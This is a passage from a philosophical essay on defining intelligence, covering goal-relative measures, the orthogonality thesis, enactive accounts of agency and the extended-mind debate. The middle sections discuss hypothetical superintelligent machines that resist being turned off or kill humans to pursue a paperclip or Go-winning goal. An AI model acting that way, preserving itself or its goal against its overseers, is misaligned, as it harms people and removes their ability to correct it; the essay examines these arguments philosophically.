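Choosing a concept and judges reintroduces a standard. A horse and a car are both examples of transport, but a car would be a poor answer if the concept were "mammal". Ng replies that choosing a concept doesn't mean judging it to be right or good. In Ng's account, concepts that serve human needs become more common, so people study them more. That explains why a measurer might choose transport over things heavier than a piano, but the measurer still has to choose. WorstFish does badly if the concept is "good chess moves" and perfectly if it is "the worst available move".

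The definition also seems too broad. It allows S′ to be an exact copy of S, in which case no judge can find a gap and Δ is zero, so a photocopier would count as perfectly intelligent about drawings. Ng accepts that systems which rely heavily on memory can qualify, and also counts a species producing offspring as an expression of intelligence. Chollet's measure, by contrast, gives a low score to any system that already has a skill and doesn't need to learn it. Ng treats speed of learning as a separate dimension. People ordinarily call both quick learners and accomplished experts intelligent, so each definition captures only part of the usual meaning.

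Empowerment and causal entropic forces come closest to being value-free, but a beginner can have as much of either as a grandmaster. Predictive ability belongs more clearly to the agent, and the only standard it requires is accuracy. It is part of what people mean by intelligence, though someone could predict every consequence of their actions and still choose badly. The measures proposed by Chollet, Yudkowsky, Taylor and Ng get nearer to the ordinary meaning in different ways, but each needs a task, a ranking, a list of useful means or a concept. This doesn't prove that no value-free definition could work, but it suggests that it is hard to leave success out of a definition and still distinguish acting intelligently from merely having an effect.

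### Any goal at any level

The orthogonality thesis, a well-known claim about AI, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". The usual example is a brilliant machine that wants nothing except as many paperclips as possible. If intelligence requires a standard of success, it may seem that it can't be independent of goals in this way.

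Measuring intelligence relative to a goal doesn't contradict the thesis, because the measure requires a goal but works equally well with any goal. The thesis then says that for almost any goal g and almost any level n, there could be an agent whose final goal is g and whose intelligence relative to g is n. Similarly, a key fits well or badly only relative to some lock, yet a locksmith could make a good key for almost any lock.

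The chess programs are a small example. WorstFish uses Stockfish's ranking but plays the lowest-ranked move, so a small change at the last step reverses the program's goal without changing the analysis. A first-rate player of the reversed game would also need a different analysis, but nothing suggests that such a program is impossible.

It is harder to say that two agents with different goals are equally intelligent, because that requires a scale that works across goals. Yudkowsky's measure in bits would provide one if people could agree how to count outcomes. The claim that intelligence can be very high relative to almost any goal doesn't require such a scale.

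A definition that fixed one standard would give a different answer. If "intelligent" meant "good at living well with others", the paperclip machine would be unintelligent and the orthogonality thesis would be false. People who use "intelligent" as a term of praise may have a definition like this in mind when they find the thesis absurd.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. On the strong version, almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any given environment. On the weak version, each pairing is possible in some environment. The mathematician Olle Häggström tells a story that counts against the strong version. A machine whose final goal is to maximize paperclips is captured by a more powerful machine that cares about ecosystems. The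 captor threatens to smash the captive and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the captive changes its final goal to protecting ecosystems, the captor will instead maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. A captive clever enough to understand the offer will give up its goal, because doing so results in more paperclips.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects the thesis on biological grounds. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario completely separates intelligence from values, which evolved together in organisms. That may well be a good reason to expect that no animal will ever care only about paperclips, but it is a weaker reason to think that no possible agent could, since engineers can build things that evolution never would. Taylor raises a doubt that also applies to machines. As an agent learns, it may replace the concepts used to express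 its goals. A machine that discovered a new physics would have to work out what "paperclip" meant in the new terms, and it might not find a single obvious translation.

### An argument that may change the subject

The orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, is a premise in a common argument that superintelligent AI is an existential risk to humanity. The other premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises.

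In the first premise, they say, "intelligence" means general intelligence, which covers all human mental abilities at or above the human level. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving whatever goal one has. A machine that surpassed people at everything would also surpass them at ethical reasoning, so it would presumably realise that killing everyone to make paperclips was wrong and change its goal. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might keep its goal, but it wouldn't be the machine described in the first premise.

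Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. Writers on AI risk suppose that it will think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and perhaps that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. They never seem to suppose that it will think "Killing all humans has negative utility". Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary, because they see no reason why a machine that can work out what is relevant to its goal would stop before asking whether the goal is a good one.

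In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the machine can consider the ethical thought without accepting it. Greater intelligence makes a machine less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, for example, because the belief is false. If "negative utility" means "fewer games won", then a machine that cares only about Go will correctly judge that killing everyone has no negative utility in itself. If the phrase means something else, such as more suffering, the machine may agree that killing everyone has negative utility but not care.

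He gives a similar answer about questioning goals. If the paperclip machine considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, its only criterion for "better" is the number of paperclips. Keeping its present goal will usually produce more of them. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't move beyond this narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal had always been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal", rather than simply making paperclips.

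The objection that "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises therefore fails unless understanding ethics also motivates an agent to act ethically. Someone can reason very well about a code of conduct without wanting to follow it. A historian may explain better than any knight when honour required a duel, yet feel no urge to fight one. So a machine could be generally intelligent in the same sense in both premises, be able to reason about ethics, and still pursue the goal of making paperclips.

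Some philosophers think that understanding what is right motivates an agent to do it. According to Häggström, this would save humanity from the paperclip machine only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them makes the agent act on them. He is sceptical of this combination but doesn't rule it out, and he admits that his answer to Lindenfors is partly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals such as making paperclips are possible. Even if all three conditions held, the moral truth might not favour human survival. Reflection might also lead intelligent agents to a handful of final goals, rather than to a single one or to none in particular.

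### Questioning one's goals

*Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, a philosophy student thesis by Guan, argues without relying on claims about AI risk that achieving one's goals isn't enough for intelligence. Someone may get rich because house prices rise in their neighbourhood, and a student may solve a mathematics problem by blindly following a procedure, but in Guan's view neither success shows intelligence. Guan proposes that intelligence comes from a network of motivations and the ability to adapt them.

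A defender of instrumental intelligence can easily explain the first example. The homeowner was lucky and would probably not do as well in another town, so they lack a disposition to succeed. The student is a harder case, because the procedure may work on every problem of that kind. But the student will get stuck when the problem changes. Tests across a wide range of environments, as Legg and Hutter propose, would reveal this, as would tests of learning, which Chollet emphasizes. These examples support a demanding version of instrumental intelligence at least as well as they support Guan's alternative.

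Häggström goes further, saying he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. Much of what people call questioning their goals does serve a further goal. Suppose a woman works for thirty years to become head of the family firm because she wants her father's respect, and then learns that he had always hoped she would be a musician. It would have been intelligent to question her ambition earlier because it was a poor means to his respect, which she wanted more.

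Final goals are different, because they serve no further goal. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. The man supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems, and Rawls described him as otherwise intelligent. He might have considered other ways of living, understood them perfectly and gone back to counting grass. Anyone who thinks this shows a lack of intelligence has to say what standard he has failed to meet. That standard would have to be a view about which lives are worth living, since he is already living as he wants to. A definition of intelligence that included such a view would endorse a value as well as needing one.

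## Whose values count: the system's own, its designer's or an observer's?

Rawls's man counts grass because he wants to. WorstFish plays the worst move because a programmer wrote it that way, but an opponent who has never seen the code may describe it as trying to lose. So a goal might belong to the system that pursues it, to the system's designer, or to an observer who finds the goal useful for describing what the system does. If all goals came from observers, any definition of intelligence in terms of goals would make intelligence depend on an observer's point of view. But intelligence could depend on a standard that comes from the system itself if some systems have goals or needs of their own.

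### Better and worse for a bacterium

In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) hold that meaning and value are real features of living things, bound up with the way an organism establishes and maintains itself. They reject the view, which they say has become customary since Kant, that purpose in organisms is a bias the observer adds. On that view, a biologist who says that the heart is for pumping blood means only that organisms look as if they had purposes. Weber and Varela's paper belongs to the enactive approach, whose defenders think that living things give significance to their surroundings by acting in them.

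The standard example is a bacterium in sugary water, which Thompson (2011) describes in detail in *Living Ways of Sense Making*. Many bacteria swim by rotating threads called flagella. When the threads turn together, they form a propeller and the cell swims in one direction. When they don't, it tumbles at random. As it swims, the cell registers whether the sugar level is rising or falling. It keeps going while the level rises and tumbles when the level falls, until it happens to face a direction in which the level rises again. In this way it can travel a long distance towards food.

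Thompson points out that sucrose is food only in relation to a cell that feeds on it, and that nothing in the molecule's structure makes it food. The cell needs food because it has to keep rebuilding itself, including its membrane, or it falls apart. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production autopoiesis. The cell's own chemistry therefore divides its surroundings into what helps it continue and what harms it. Barandiaran and Egbert (2014) observe in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following* that a bacterium can fail to move up a sugar gradient, but it makes little sense to speak of a planet failing at anything.

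Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, build a definition of an agent on this idea. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, be the active source of what it does, and regulate what it does by norms that come from its own organisation. They test these conditions on several cases:

| Case | Marks itself off? | Active source? | Meets its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
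| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The condition that an agent be an active source is the hardest to state. The wind supplies most of the energy when a bird glides, yet gliding is something the bird does. A diver in mid-air moves much like someone who has fallen off the same cliff. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require only that an agent adjust the conditions under which it interacts with its surroundings, as the diver does by jumping, and not that it supply the energy for its actions. They also allow for agents that aren't alive, since a network of brain patterns or social habits might sustain itself as a cell does. But they think people usually call robots agents for weaker reasons, such as that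 their parts hold together or that they do what their designers wanted.

Self-production is not quite enough for norms of this kind. Chemists have made tiny bubbles that produce and even repair their own membranes, but these bubbles can't adjust to changes around them as a bacterium does, and they either last or burst. To explain why more sugar is *better* than less, Thompson adds Ezequiel Di Paolo's requirement of adaptivity, which is that the system must register whether its conditions are improving or deteriorating and respond accordingly. Barrett objects that the enactive writers still haven't made clear what they mean by value. In particular, it is hard to tell whether Weber and Varela go beyond a "purely proscriptive" view, which forbids only what would destroy the organism.

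The usual description of the bacterium comes partly from an observer. Barandiaran and colleagues note that the cell has no access to its own movement through space. It detects only a series of changes in the strength of one signal, so "swimming up a gradient" is the biologist's description. But the cell would need food even if nobody had ever observed it.

### Values that form along the way

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, think that most accounts of intelligence introduce values too early. Legg and Hutter's agent starts with a reward to maximise, and the enactive organism starts with an identity to preserve. But some process had to form the agent, and it can't have served the agent's values, because the agent didn't exist yet. Weinbaum and Veitas call this process individuation, a term from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, and regard it as a kind of intelligence.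 Evolution is their most important example, since it produced organisms that solve problems nobody had posed.

They use a market to illustrate how a value forms. Several vendors sell the same thing, and buyers haggling at different stalls agree on very different prices. As news of the deals spreads, the prices converge, though nobody fixed the final price beforehand. Once a value has settled and a system resists changes to it, as a body resists changes in its temperature, that value becomes part of what makes the system what it is. Even then, the system may replace its parts and relations a few at a time until it has become something radically different, which makes the instruction "preserve yourself" vague.

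This is a plausible account of where some standards come from, and people do acquire goals they didn't start with. But it doesn't show that intelligence can do without a standard. Weinbaum and Veitas propose to measure open-ended intelligence by combining how strongly the states of a system's parts depend on one another with how many distinct behaviours the whole can produce. A collection of unconnected parts has the greatest variety, but they call it stupid. They want a balance of coordination and variety but don't specify a formula for it. Whoever does will have to decide how to weigh one against the other. Coordination isn't always intelligent either, since a crowd can be highly coordinated in a panic.

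### Borrowed goals

Bruiger (2021) argues in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* that things matter to an organism because its existence depends on its surroundings, and that nothing matters to a machine in this way. Bruiger concludes that a tool shows only the "derived intelligence" of whoever designs or uses it. On this view, an AI system's intelligence belongs to its creators unless the system is an artificial organism.

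A tool's goals are borrowed. When a thermostat breaks, its owner gets cold, but nothing has gone wrong for the thermostat, which has no point of view. It doesn't follow that a tool's intelligence is borrowed too. A court interpreter works towards the goals of whoever is speaking and may not care who wins the case, but the skill is the interpreter's own. Similarly, WorstFish got its goal from a programmer, but the programmer couldn't have ranked the moves without Stockfish. The programmers of Ned Block's imaginary conversation machine, by contrast, had chosen every reply in advance, so it is reasonable to say that the intelligence was theirs.

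Many real systems fall between these two. In *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence* and a companion note, Sutton (2001) complained that AI researchers left too much of the work to designers and too little to the system. Deep Blue checked its moves by searching ahead, but it judged the resulting positions with a scoring function that people had tuned and that it never assessed for itself. The backgammon program TD-Gammon assessed and improved its own scoring function. Less of its competence therefore came from its designer than in Deep Blue's case, although people chose the goal of winning for both programs.

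A system can also have a purpose that no designer gave it. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that a biological trait's function is whatever its earlier copies did that explains why the trait survived. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so pumping is the heart's function. A diseased heart that can't pump is failing at that function. Training resembles selection in that it repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network in ways that improve its score, so one could say that the network's function is to do whatever earned the score. The fact that a person chose how to score the network doesn't rule this out, since people also choose which pigeons to breed, and a racing pigeon's wings are still for flying.

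This makes functions facts about a system's history, but the history may not pick out a single function. A frog snaps at small dark things that move. In the ponds where frogs evolved, most of these were insects, so the same history fits both "catch insects" and "snap at small dark moving things". A frog that swallows a lead pellet has made a mistake under the first description but not under the second.

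A system's ability also doesn't seem to depend on its history. Suppose a faulty disk scrambles a holiday photograph into an exact copy of WorstFish. Nobody designed this copy and no selection process produced it, so on Millikan's view it has no function. It would still play the same moves and win the same games at the club. A function is what a system is supposed to do, and a system can do something without being supposed to do it.

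### Behaviour fits too many goals

An observer who knows nothing about a system's design or history cannot determine its goal from its behaviour alone. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer goals by calculating which rewards would make an agent's observed behaviour optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noticed that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) includes this point in its argument. If every outcome has a reward of zero, every policy has a total reward of zero, so any behaviour is optimal for an agent that is indifferent to all outcomes.

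Excluding the zero reward by decree still leaves many other possible rewards. Someone watching WorstFish could suppose that it wants to lose and is good at it, or that it wants to win and chooses as badly as possible. Both hypotheses predict the same moves, because reversing both the goal and the competence leaves the behaviour unchanged. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to separate what an irrational agent wants from the way it goes wrong.

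Experiments can rule out some explanations of what bacteria value. If a biologist moves the sugar and the bacteria follow it, they weren't heading for a particular spot in the dish. But a reward of zero for every outcome fits their behaviour in every such experiment, so the biologist needs a further assumption, for instance that agents don't put in so much effort for no reward.

The enactive writers can answer this better than most because they don't rely on behaviour alone. A biochemist could discover that a bacterium needs food by studying its metabolism, even if the cell never moved. Barandiaran and colleagues say that claims about norms have much weaker support when they are based only on behaviour than when they are based on how the system is organised. A similar study of WorstFish could not reveal a need to lose, because its continued existence doesn't depend on losing.

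### Goals as explanations

Daniel Dennett saw attributing goals by interpreting behaviour as a useful way to predict what a system will do. He distinguished three methods of prediction: using physics, using knowledge of how the system is designed to work, and taking the "intentional stance", which means treating the system as having beliefs and desires and asking what it would be sensible for it to do. People routinely take this stance when playing against a chess computer. They assume that it wants to win and look for its best move, since they cannot calculate what its circuits will do.

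Dennett admitted that one could take the intentional stance towards a lectern, by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. But this predicts nothing that we didn't already know. The stance is worth taking only when it helps us predict something, so Dennett has a reason to dismiss the goals of lecterns and dropped stones.

Sutton (2016), in *The Definition of Intelligence*, builds a definition on Dennett's idea. He starts from John McCarthy's description of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He then says that having a goal is a matter of the relationship between a system and an observer, not a property of the system. A system has a goal if the observer can understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. A thermostat has the goal of keeping the house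 at a constant temperature for a home-owner, who thinks of it that way, but not for an engineer repairing it, who has to think about its parts. Similarly, a weak player may do best to think of a chess computer as trying to checkmate them, while its programmer may predict its moves better by thinking about the code.

On Sutton's definition, the same chess computer is a goal-achieving system for its opponent but not for its programmer. Turing made a similar point about when we are inclined to *see* intelligence in a machine, but Sutton applies it to whether the machine has a goal.

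The thermostat example doesn't quite support this. If the owner sets it to 20 degrees and the house stays at 12, the device is still obeying the laws of physics. The engineer knows it needs repair only because it is supposed to keep the house at 20. So the engineer uses the goal to detect the fault and the mechanism to locate it.

Thinking about outcomes works for a thermostat and not for a stone because the thermostat's responses tend to bring about the same result in different circumstances. If someone opens a window in January, it turns the heating on, and if the sun warms the room, it turns the heating off. It does this whether or not anyone finds it useful. Dennett would agree, since he said that beings who could predict all our movements from physics, but never thought of us as having beliefs and desires, would miss patterns that are really there. An observer's interests can determine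 whether a goal is worth mentioning without determining whether the pattern exists.

### Agency and frames of reference

Abel and colleagues extend the argument from goals to agency as a whole. They divide agency into four conditions, adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues, and claim that applying each one requires a choice that the system itself doesn't dictate. They call this set of choices a reference frame.

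- *Individuality.* An agent has a boundary. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which one can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. A thermostat might or might not include the furnace.
- *Source of action.* An agent originates what it does. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its fall. Researchers can settle less obvious cases with a model of causes and effects, but whether the model contains an agent can depend on which variables they put into it.
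- *Normativity.* An agent has a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, so one needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- *Adaptivity.* An agent adjusts its behaviour to what it observes. A thermostat does so if any change in its output counts. If only a change in its *rule* counts, it doesn't, because it always responds to the same temperature in the same way.

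Abel and colleagues call this a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. The argument shows convincingly that people can disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent while agreeing on every fact about its wiring. But Abel and colleagues shift between claiming that any *measurement* of agency requires a frame and claiming that agency itself is relative, because the choices in the frame are arbitrary.

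The claim about relativity is harder to establish. In physics, a car's speed depends on the frame of reference, but observers in every frame agree on whether two cars collide. Showing that the verdict on a thermostat differs between some frames doesn't show that the verdict on a bacterium differs between all reasonable frames. Abel and colleagues themselves say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. If one principle turned out to be much better than the others, the choice of frame wouldn't be arbitrary.

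Barandiaran and colleagues propose including a process in the system if it depends on other processes in the network and also helps to sustain some of them. The bacterium's membrane qualifies, because the metabolism produces it and can't continue without it. The sugar doesn't qualify, because it doesn't depend on the cell, even though the cell needs it. Abel and colleagues could correctly reply that adopting this rule is itself a choice of frame. But that choice doesn't change how the processes depend on one another, just as the rule people chose for what counts as a planet doesn't change Pluto's orbit.

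Barandiaran and colleagues also argue that observers can't be what makes something an agent. An observer is an agent too, so a second observer would have to mark off the first, a third the second, and so on forever. This is a good argument against the view that being an agent consists in being treated as one. It has less force against the claim about measurement, because someone can measure a table without ever having been measured.

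Abel and colleagues leave open what this implies for intelligence, because they think it isn't yet clear whether intelligence requires agency. If it does, nobody can judge a system's intelligence without a frame. The chess club example suggests that some judgments of skill don't depend on agency. Because the club has supplied the goal, its members can agree that WorstFish is very good at the reversed game without deciding whether the program originates its actions or wants anything.

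### Surviving and doing well

If the enactive writers are right, some standards exist without anyone holding them. Some directions were better than others for a bacterium to swim in before anyone existed to judge them. Intelligence could then depend on values, in the sense of needs, without depending on anyone's valuing. Ashby's homeostat also had a standard that nobody needed to care about, but Ashby had built the safe range into the machine, whereas a bacterium's limits come from its own chemistry. So even if every judgment of intelligence requires a standard, it doesn't follow that intelligence depends on the observer.

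The obvious objection is that a system can persist without doing well. In the simplest version of the biological view, which Bruiger gives, intelligence is the ability to survive, and all living things are successful by definition. A bacterial spore that lies dormant for a century would then count as highly successful, and a mathematician's best proof would be irrelevant to her intelligence unless it helped to keep her alive.

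Barandiaran and colleagues think norms can also belong to psychological and cultural patterns that sustain themselves, so an agent's norms need not all concern its biological survival. A violinist's habits of listening, practising and performing might form such a pattern. A wrong note would then be a failure by the violinist's own norms, even though it doesn't threaten the violinist's survival. But smoking is a self-sustaining pattern too. Craving leads to a cigarette, the cigarette brings relief, and the relief strengthens the habit. The norm here is to get the next cigarette, and following it may be very bad for the smoker.

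The objection is correct if "doing well" means having a good life, because a pattern that keeps itself going isn't necessarily good, even for the person who has it. But a definition of intelligence doesn't need a standard that anyone endorses. A smoker who finds a cigarette on a Sunday night in a village with no shop may have been very clever about it, and a friend who wishes they would quit can admit this.

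The objection is more serious if "doing well" means succeeding at the things people are ordinarily called intelligent for. The bacterium shows that standards can exist in nature, but not that people judge intelligence by them. A mathematician judges a proof by whether each step follows. The practice of mathematics may sustain itself somewhat as a cell does, but a proof with a gap in it is faulty whether or not the practice survives.

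Natural norms can also conflict. Weinbaum and Veitas give the example of a cell that mutates and becomes cancerous. It may be as stable as a healthy cell, so it does well by the standard of keeping itself going, but it disrupts its organ and may disable the person. The cell and the person each have needs, and no observer invented either set. A doctor will put the patient first. A scientist who wanted to know how well the tumour was solving its problems would get different answers depending on whether they treated each cell or the whole body as the system.

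## Is intelligence a property of the agent or of the agent with its surroundings?

We can treat either a cell or the whole body as the system, and a similar choice arises with everyday intelligence. When a man finds a museum with the help of a notebook, the intelligence might belong to him, or to him and the notebook together. Barack and Jaegle think intelligence belongs to the larger system, the agent-in-context, and that no agent has it alone. They mean this as a claim about which things are intelligent, not as advice about how to test people or use the word.

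### Three men who can't remember the way

Their main example has three versions. All three men have Alzheimer's disease.

- Notto is in Manhattan with a notebook that reminds him how to get around. He reaches the Metropolitan Museum efficiently.
- Otto is in Manhattan without a notebook. He turns at random and takes care not to walk into traffic or the East River. Because the streets form a regular grid, he gets to the museum in the end.
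- Wotto has lost his phone while hiking in the woods and wants to get back to his car. He also wanders at random, but nothing in the woods narrows down his search, and he can't find the car.

Otto and Wotto have the same illness and use much the same method. Only Otto arrives, and the difference is the street grid. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the grid is part of the system that navigates. Their argument runs as follows:

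1. Intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks.
2. If a system has a disposition, there is some condition under which it would respond.
3. So a system can't itself be what blocks its own disposition.
4. An agent taken alone would be blocking its own disposition, because it can't perform the task without parts of its context.
5. So the disposition belongs to the agent-in-context.

The disposition in the first step can be weak. Someone who makes barely edible pancakes can still make pancakes, whereas a rock has no potential to play tennis, so it doesn't count as even a very bad player.

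The philosopher C. B. Martin found an apparent counterexample to the second step. In his example, a live wire is attached to a device, called a fink, that makes the wire dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire seems disposed to conduct electricity when touched, but it never would. Barack and Jaegle answer that a claim about what a wire would do concerns wires as they actually are, and actual wires have no finks attached. Martin's case requires an added part, and the wire with that part is a different system.

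In the third step, Barack and Jaegle hold that there can't be an "autofink", a system that blocks its own disposition. Something outside a system can block its disposition, as the device blocks the wire's. But if the blocker is part of the system, the system as it stands would never respond, and it is hard to see what its disposition could amount to. So if a system looks like an autofink, either it lacks the disposition or someone has drawn its boundary in the wrong place.

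They illustrate the test with a battery, a wire and a socket, which together are disposed to light a bulb. None of the six smaller combinations (each part alone and each pair) would light one, so the disposition belongs to all three parts together.

But that list leaves out the bulb. The three parts light a bulb *if someone screws one in*, so the bulb is as necessary as the battery, yet Barack and Jaegle put it in the condition, not in the system. Someone who thinks intelligence belongs to individual agents can treat Manhattan as a condition too, and say that Otto is disposed to find the museum if he is in a city with a regular grid. Barack and Jaegle themselves say that Otto passes the test because he would navigate if someone placed him in Manhattan. Wotto would pass it too, because he would do just what Otto does if someone drove him there.

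So the fourth step depends on whether we count the surroundings as part of what is intelligent or as something the agent needs in order to act intelligently. A match won't light on the moon. Most people would say that the match is flammable and needs air to burn, though one could also say that being flammable is a property of the match and the air together.

### The plant and the gas

Barack and Jaegle call this problem profound. A plant is disposed to produce oxygen and can't do so without carbon dioxide, but the carbon dioxide in the air is not part of the plant. Applying their test repeatedly will identify everything a disposition needs, but it won't separate the parts that share in the disposition from those that merely have to be there.

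Barack and Jaegle therefore add a second condition. A part of the surroundings belongs to the intelligent system only if it is in the smallest system that passes the test and is not present across different types of task. Otto needs oxygen to find a museum, but he also needs it to play tennis and do sums, so oxygen is excluded. The street grid helps him navigate but doesn't help him do sums, so it is included. Otto is present in all his tasks, so the condition would exclude him too. They exempt him because they are asking which surroundings belong with a given agent, which already assumes the agent.

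The new condition doesn't seem to solve the problem that prompted it. A seedling living on its seed's reserves can take up water and bend towards a window without using carbon dioxide from the air. The gas is specific to producing oxygen, so this rule would still count it as part of the system. Barack and Jaegle could reply that plants don't perform tasks, but swimmers do, and water is specific to swimming, so the rule would also count the lake as part of the system that swims.

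The condition also has an odd result for tools that people use all the time. Suppose that Notto starts to rely on his notebook for cooking, shopping, sums and remembering his friends' names. The notebook is now present across many types of task, as oxygen is, so it no longer counts as part of the intelligent system, even though Notto depends on it more than before.

Barack and Jaegle admit that their two conditions together are neither necessary nor sufficient, and claim only to have captured a range of central cases. They add, correctly, that a vague boundary doesn't refute their thesis, since nobody can say exactly where a hill ends either. But they still need a reason to class the street grid with the battery and not with the bulb, and the conditions don't provide one.

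### Does the notebook do any of the thinking?

Otto comes from an older argument in *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which compares him with a healthy woman called Inga. Both want to visit the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street, while Otto looks up the address in the notebook he always carries. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers.

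They rely on a principle of equal treatment, which counts a process outside the head as part of thinking if we would readily call it thinking inside the head. In the video game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not just to put it in place.

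Clark and Chalmers set conditions for a notebook to count as part of someone's mind. In their example, Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, can get at it easily, and trusts what he reads there without checking. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this matters. Their conditions favour a tool that its owner uses constantly, which is the kind that Barack and Jaegle's second condition tends to exclude.

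The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa are the best-known critics of the view that cognition extends into an agent's surroundings. *The bounds of cognition* (Adams and Aizawa, 2001) points out that a process can depend on its surroundings without spreading into them. The metal strip in a thermostat expands as the room warms up, and it is connected to a heater, but the expansion takes place only in the strip. Kidneys filter blood that the heart pumps to them, but the heart does no filtering. Their *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* makes the same point with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician.

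Clark (2006) answered with a joke of the same form about a single nerve cell in a monkey's brain. Nobody supposes that the cell thinks, but it is part of something that does. This reply shows that a part of a thinking system needn't itself think, but it leaves open whether the pencil is part of such a system.

Adams and Aizawa believe that thinking does in fact stay inside the skull, for two reasons. The words in Otto's notebook mean something only because people have agreed on what they mean, whereas Inga's memory is about something without any such agreement. Otto also has to find the page and read it, which involves kinds of processing that Inga's recall doesn't. They accept that thinking could have extended outside the skull, just as some spiders inject enzymes into their prey and digest it outside their bodies.

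These are good reasons to doubt that a notebook holds beliefs. They are weaker against Barack and Jaegle, who define intelligence by success at tasks and so don't have to claim that the notebook thinks. Adams and Aizawa also observe that grandmasters consider very few lines of play while chess programs examine millions or billions, and conclude that the two processes don't belong to the same psychological kind. If intelligence is defined only by success, Stockfish can be as intelligent at chess as a grandmaster, no matter how different the processes are.

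Still, the warning about kidneys applies to success as well as to thinking. The kidneys need the whole circulation to filter blood, but the filtering happens only in them, whereas the whole circuit lights a bulb. To find out whether navigation is more like filtering blood or lighting a bulb, one could change the surroundings and see how much of the ability the agent keeps.

### Skills that travel

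A tennis player who is miles from a court, with no racquet or ball, can't serve then, but she still has the ability, like the sleeping grandmaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls this a general ability. When she stands at the service line with a racquet and ball, she has the specific ability as well.

Barack and Jaegle support their view by pointing out that agents do much worse outside the settings they are adapted to. This is certainly true of specific abilities, but the general ability still belongs to the agent, just as a player still has hers after the match.

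Many philosophers hold that all dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that two things exactly alike on the inside have the same dispositions. On that view, if Otto and Wotto are alike on the inside, they are equally good at finding their way, and Wotto has merely had bad luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) reports that David Lewis relied on this assumption but that others dispute it. Jennifer McKitrick, for example, argues that a key can lose the power to open a door when someone changes the lock.

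A property can depend on the surroundings and still belong to one thing. Even if McKitrick is right, the key is still the thing that has lost the power. Similarly, a man becomes an uncle when his sister has a baby, even if he doesn't know it, but the uncle is the man, not the family. So someone could agree with Barack and Jaegle that intelligence varies with context and still say that it belongs to the agent.

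Lewis described another possibility in *Finkish Dispositions*, that two things may each be disposed to respond to the other and produce a joint response. Otto is disposed to find places in cities with a grid, and the grid is disposed to bring patient wanderers where they want to go. His arrival is then a joint result of his disposition and the grid's. This accounts for the contrast with Wotto without adding a third thing, Otto-in-Manhattan, as the real navigator.

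We can measure how much of an ability an agent keeps when its surroundings change. Suppose two taxi drivers each make a hundred trips with satellite navigation and a hundred without it.

| | Trips on time with satellite navigation | Trips on time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 90 | 80 |
| Driver B | 92 | 30 |

With the device, B is slightly better. But B's score of 92 depends mostly on the driver and the device together, whereas A would still make most of the 90 trips on time if the device broke. Now suppose that A moves to a strange city and makes only 25 trips on time without help. A's ability can be used in a different car but not in a different city, because it was largely knowledge of the streets. If A then learns the new city in half the time that other drivers need, A has also kept an ability to learn quickly, which is closer to what most people mean by intelligence.

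An ability can therefore belong to an agent to a greater or lesser degree, depending on the range of settings in which the agent can use it. Barack and Jaegle are right about B, and many people are like B, but some people may still be like A.

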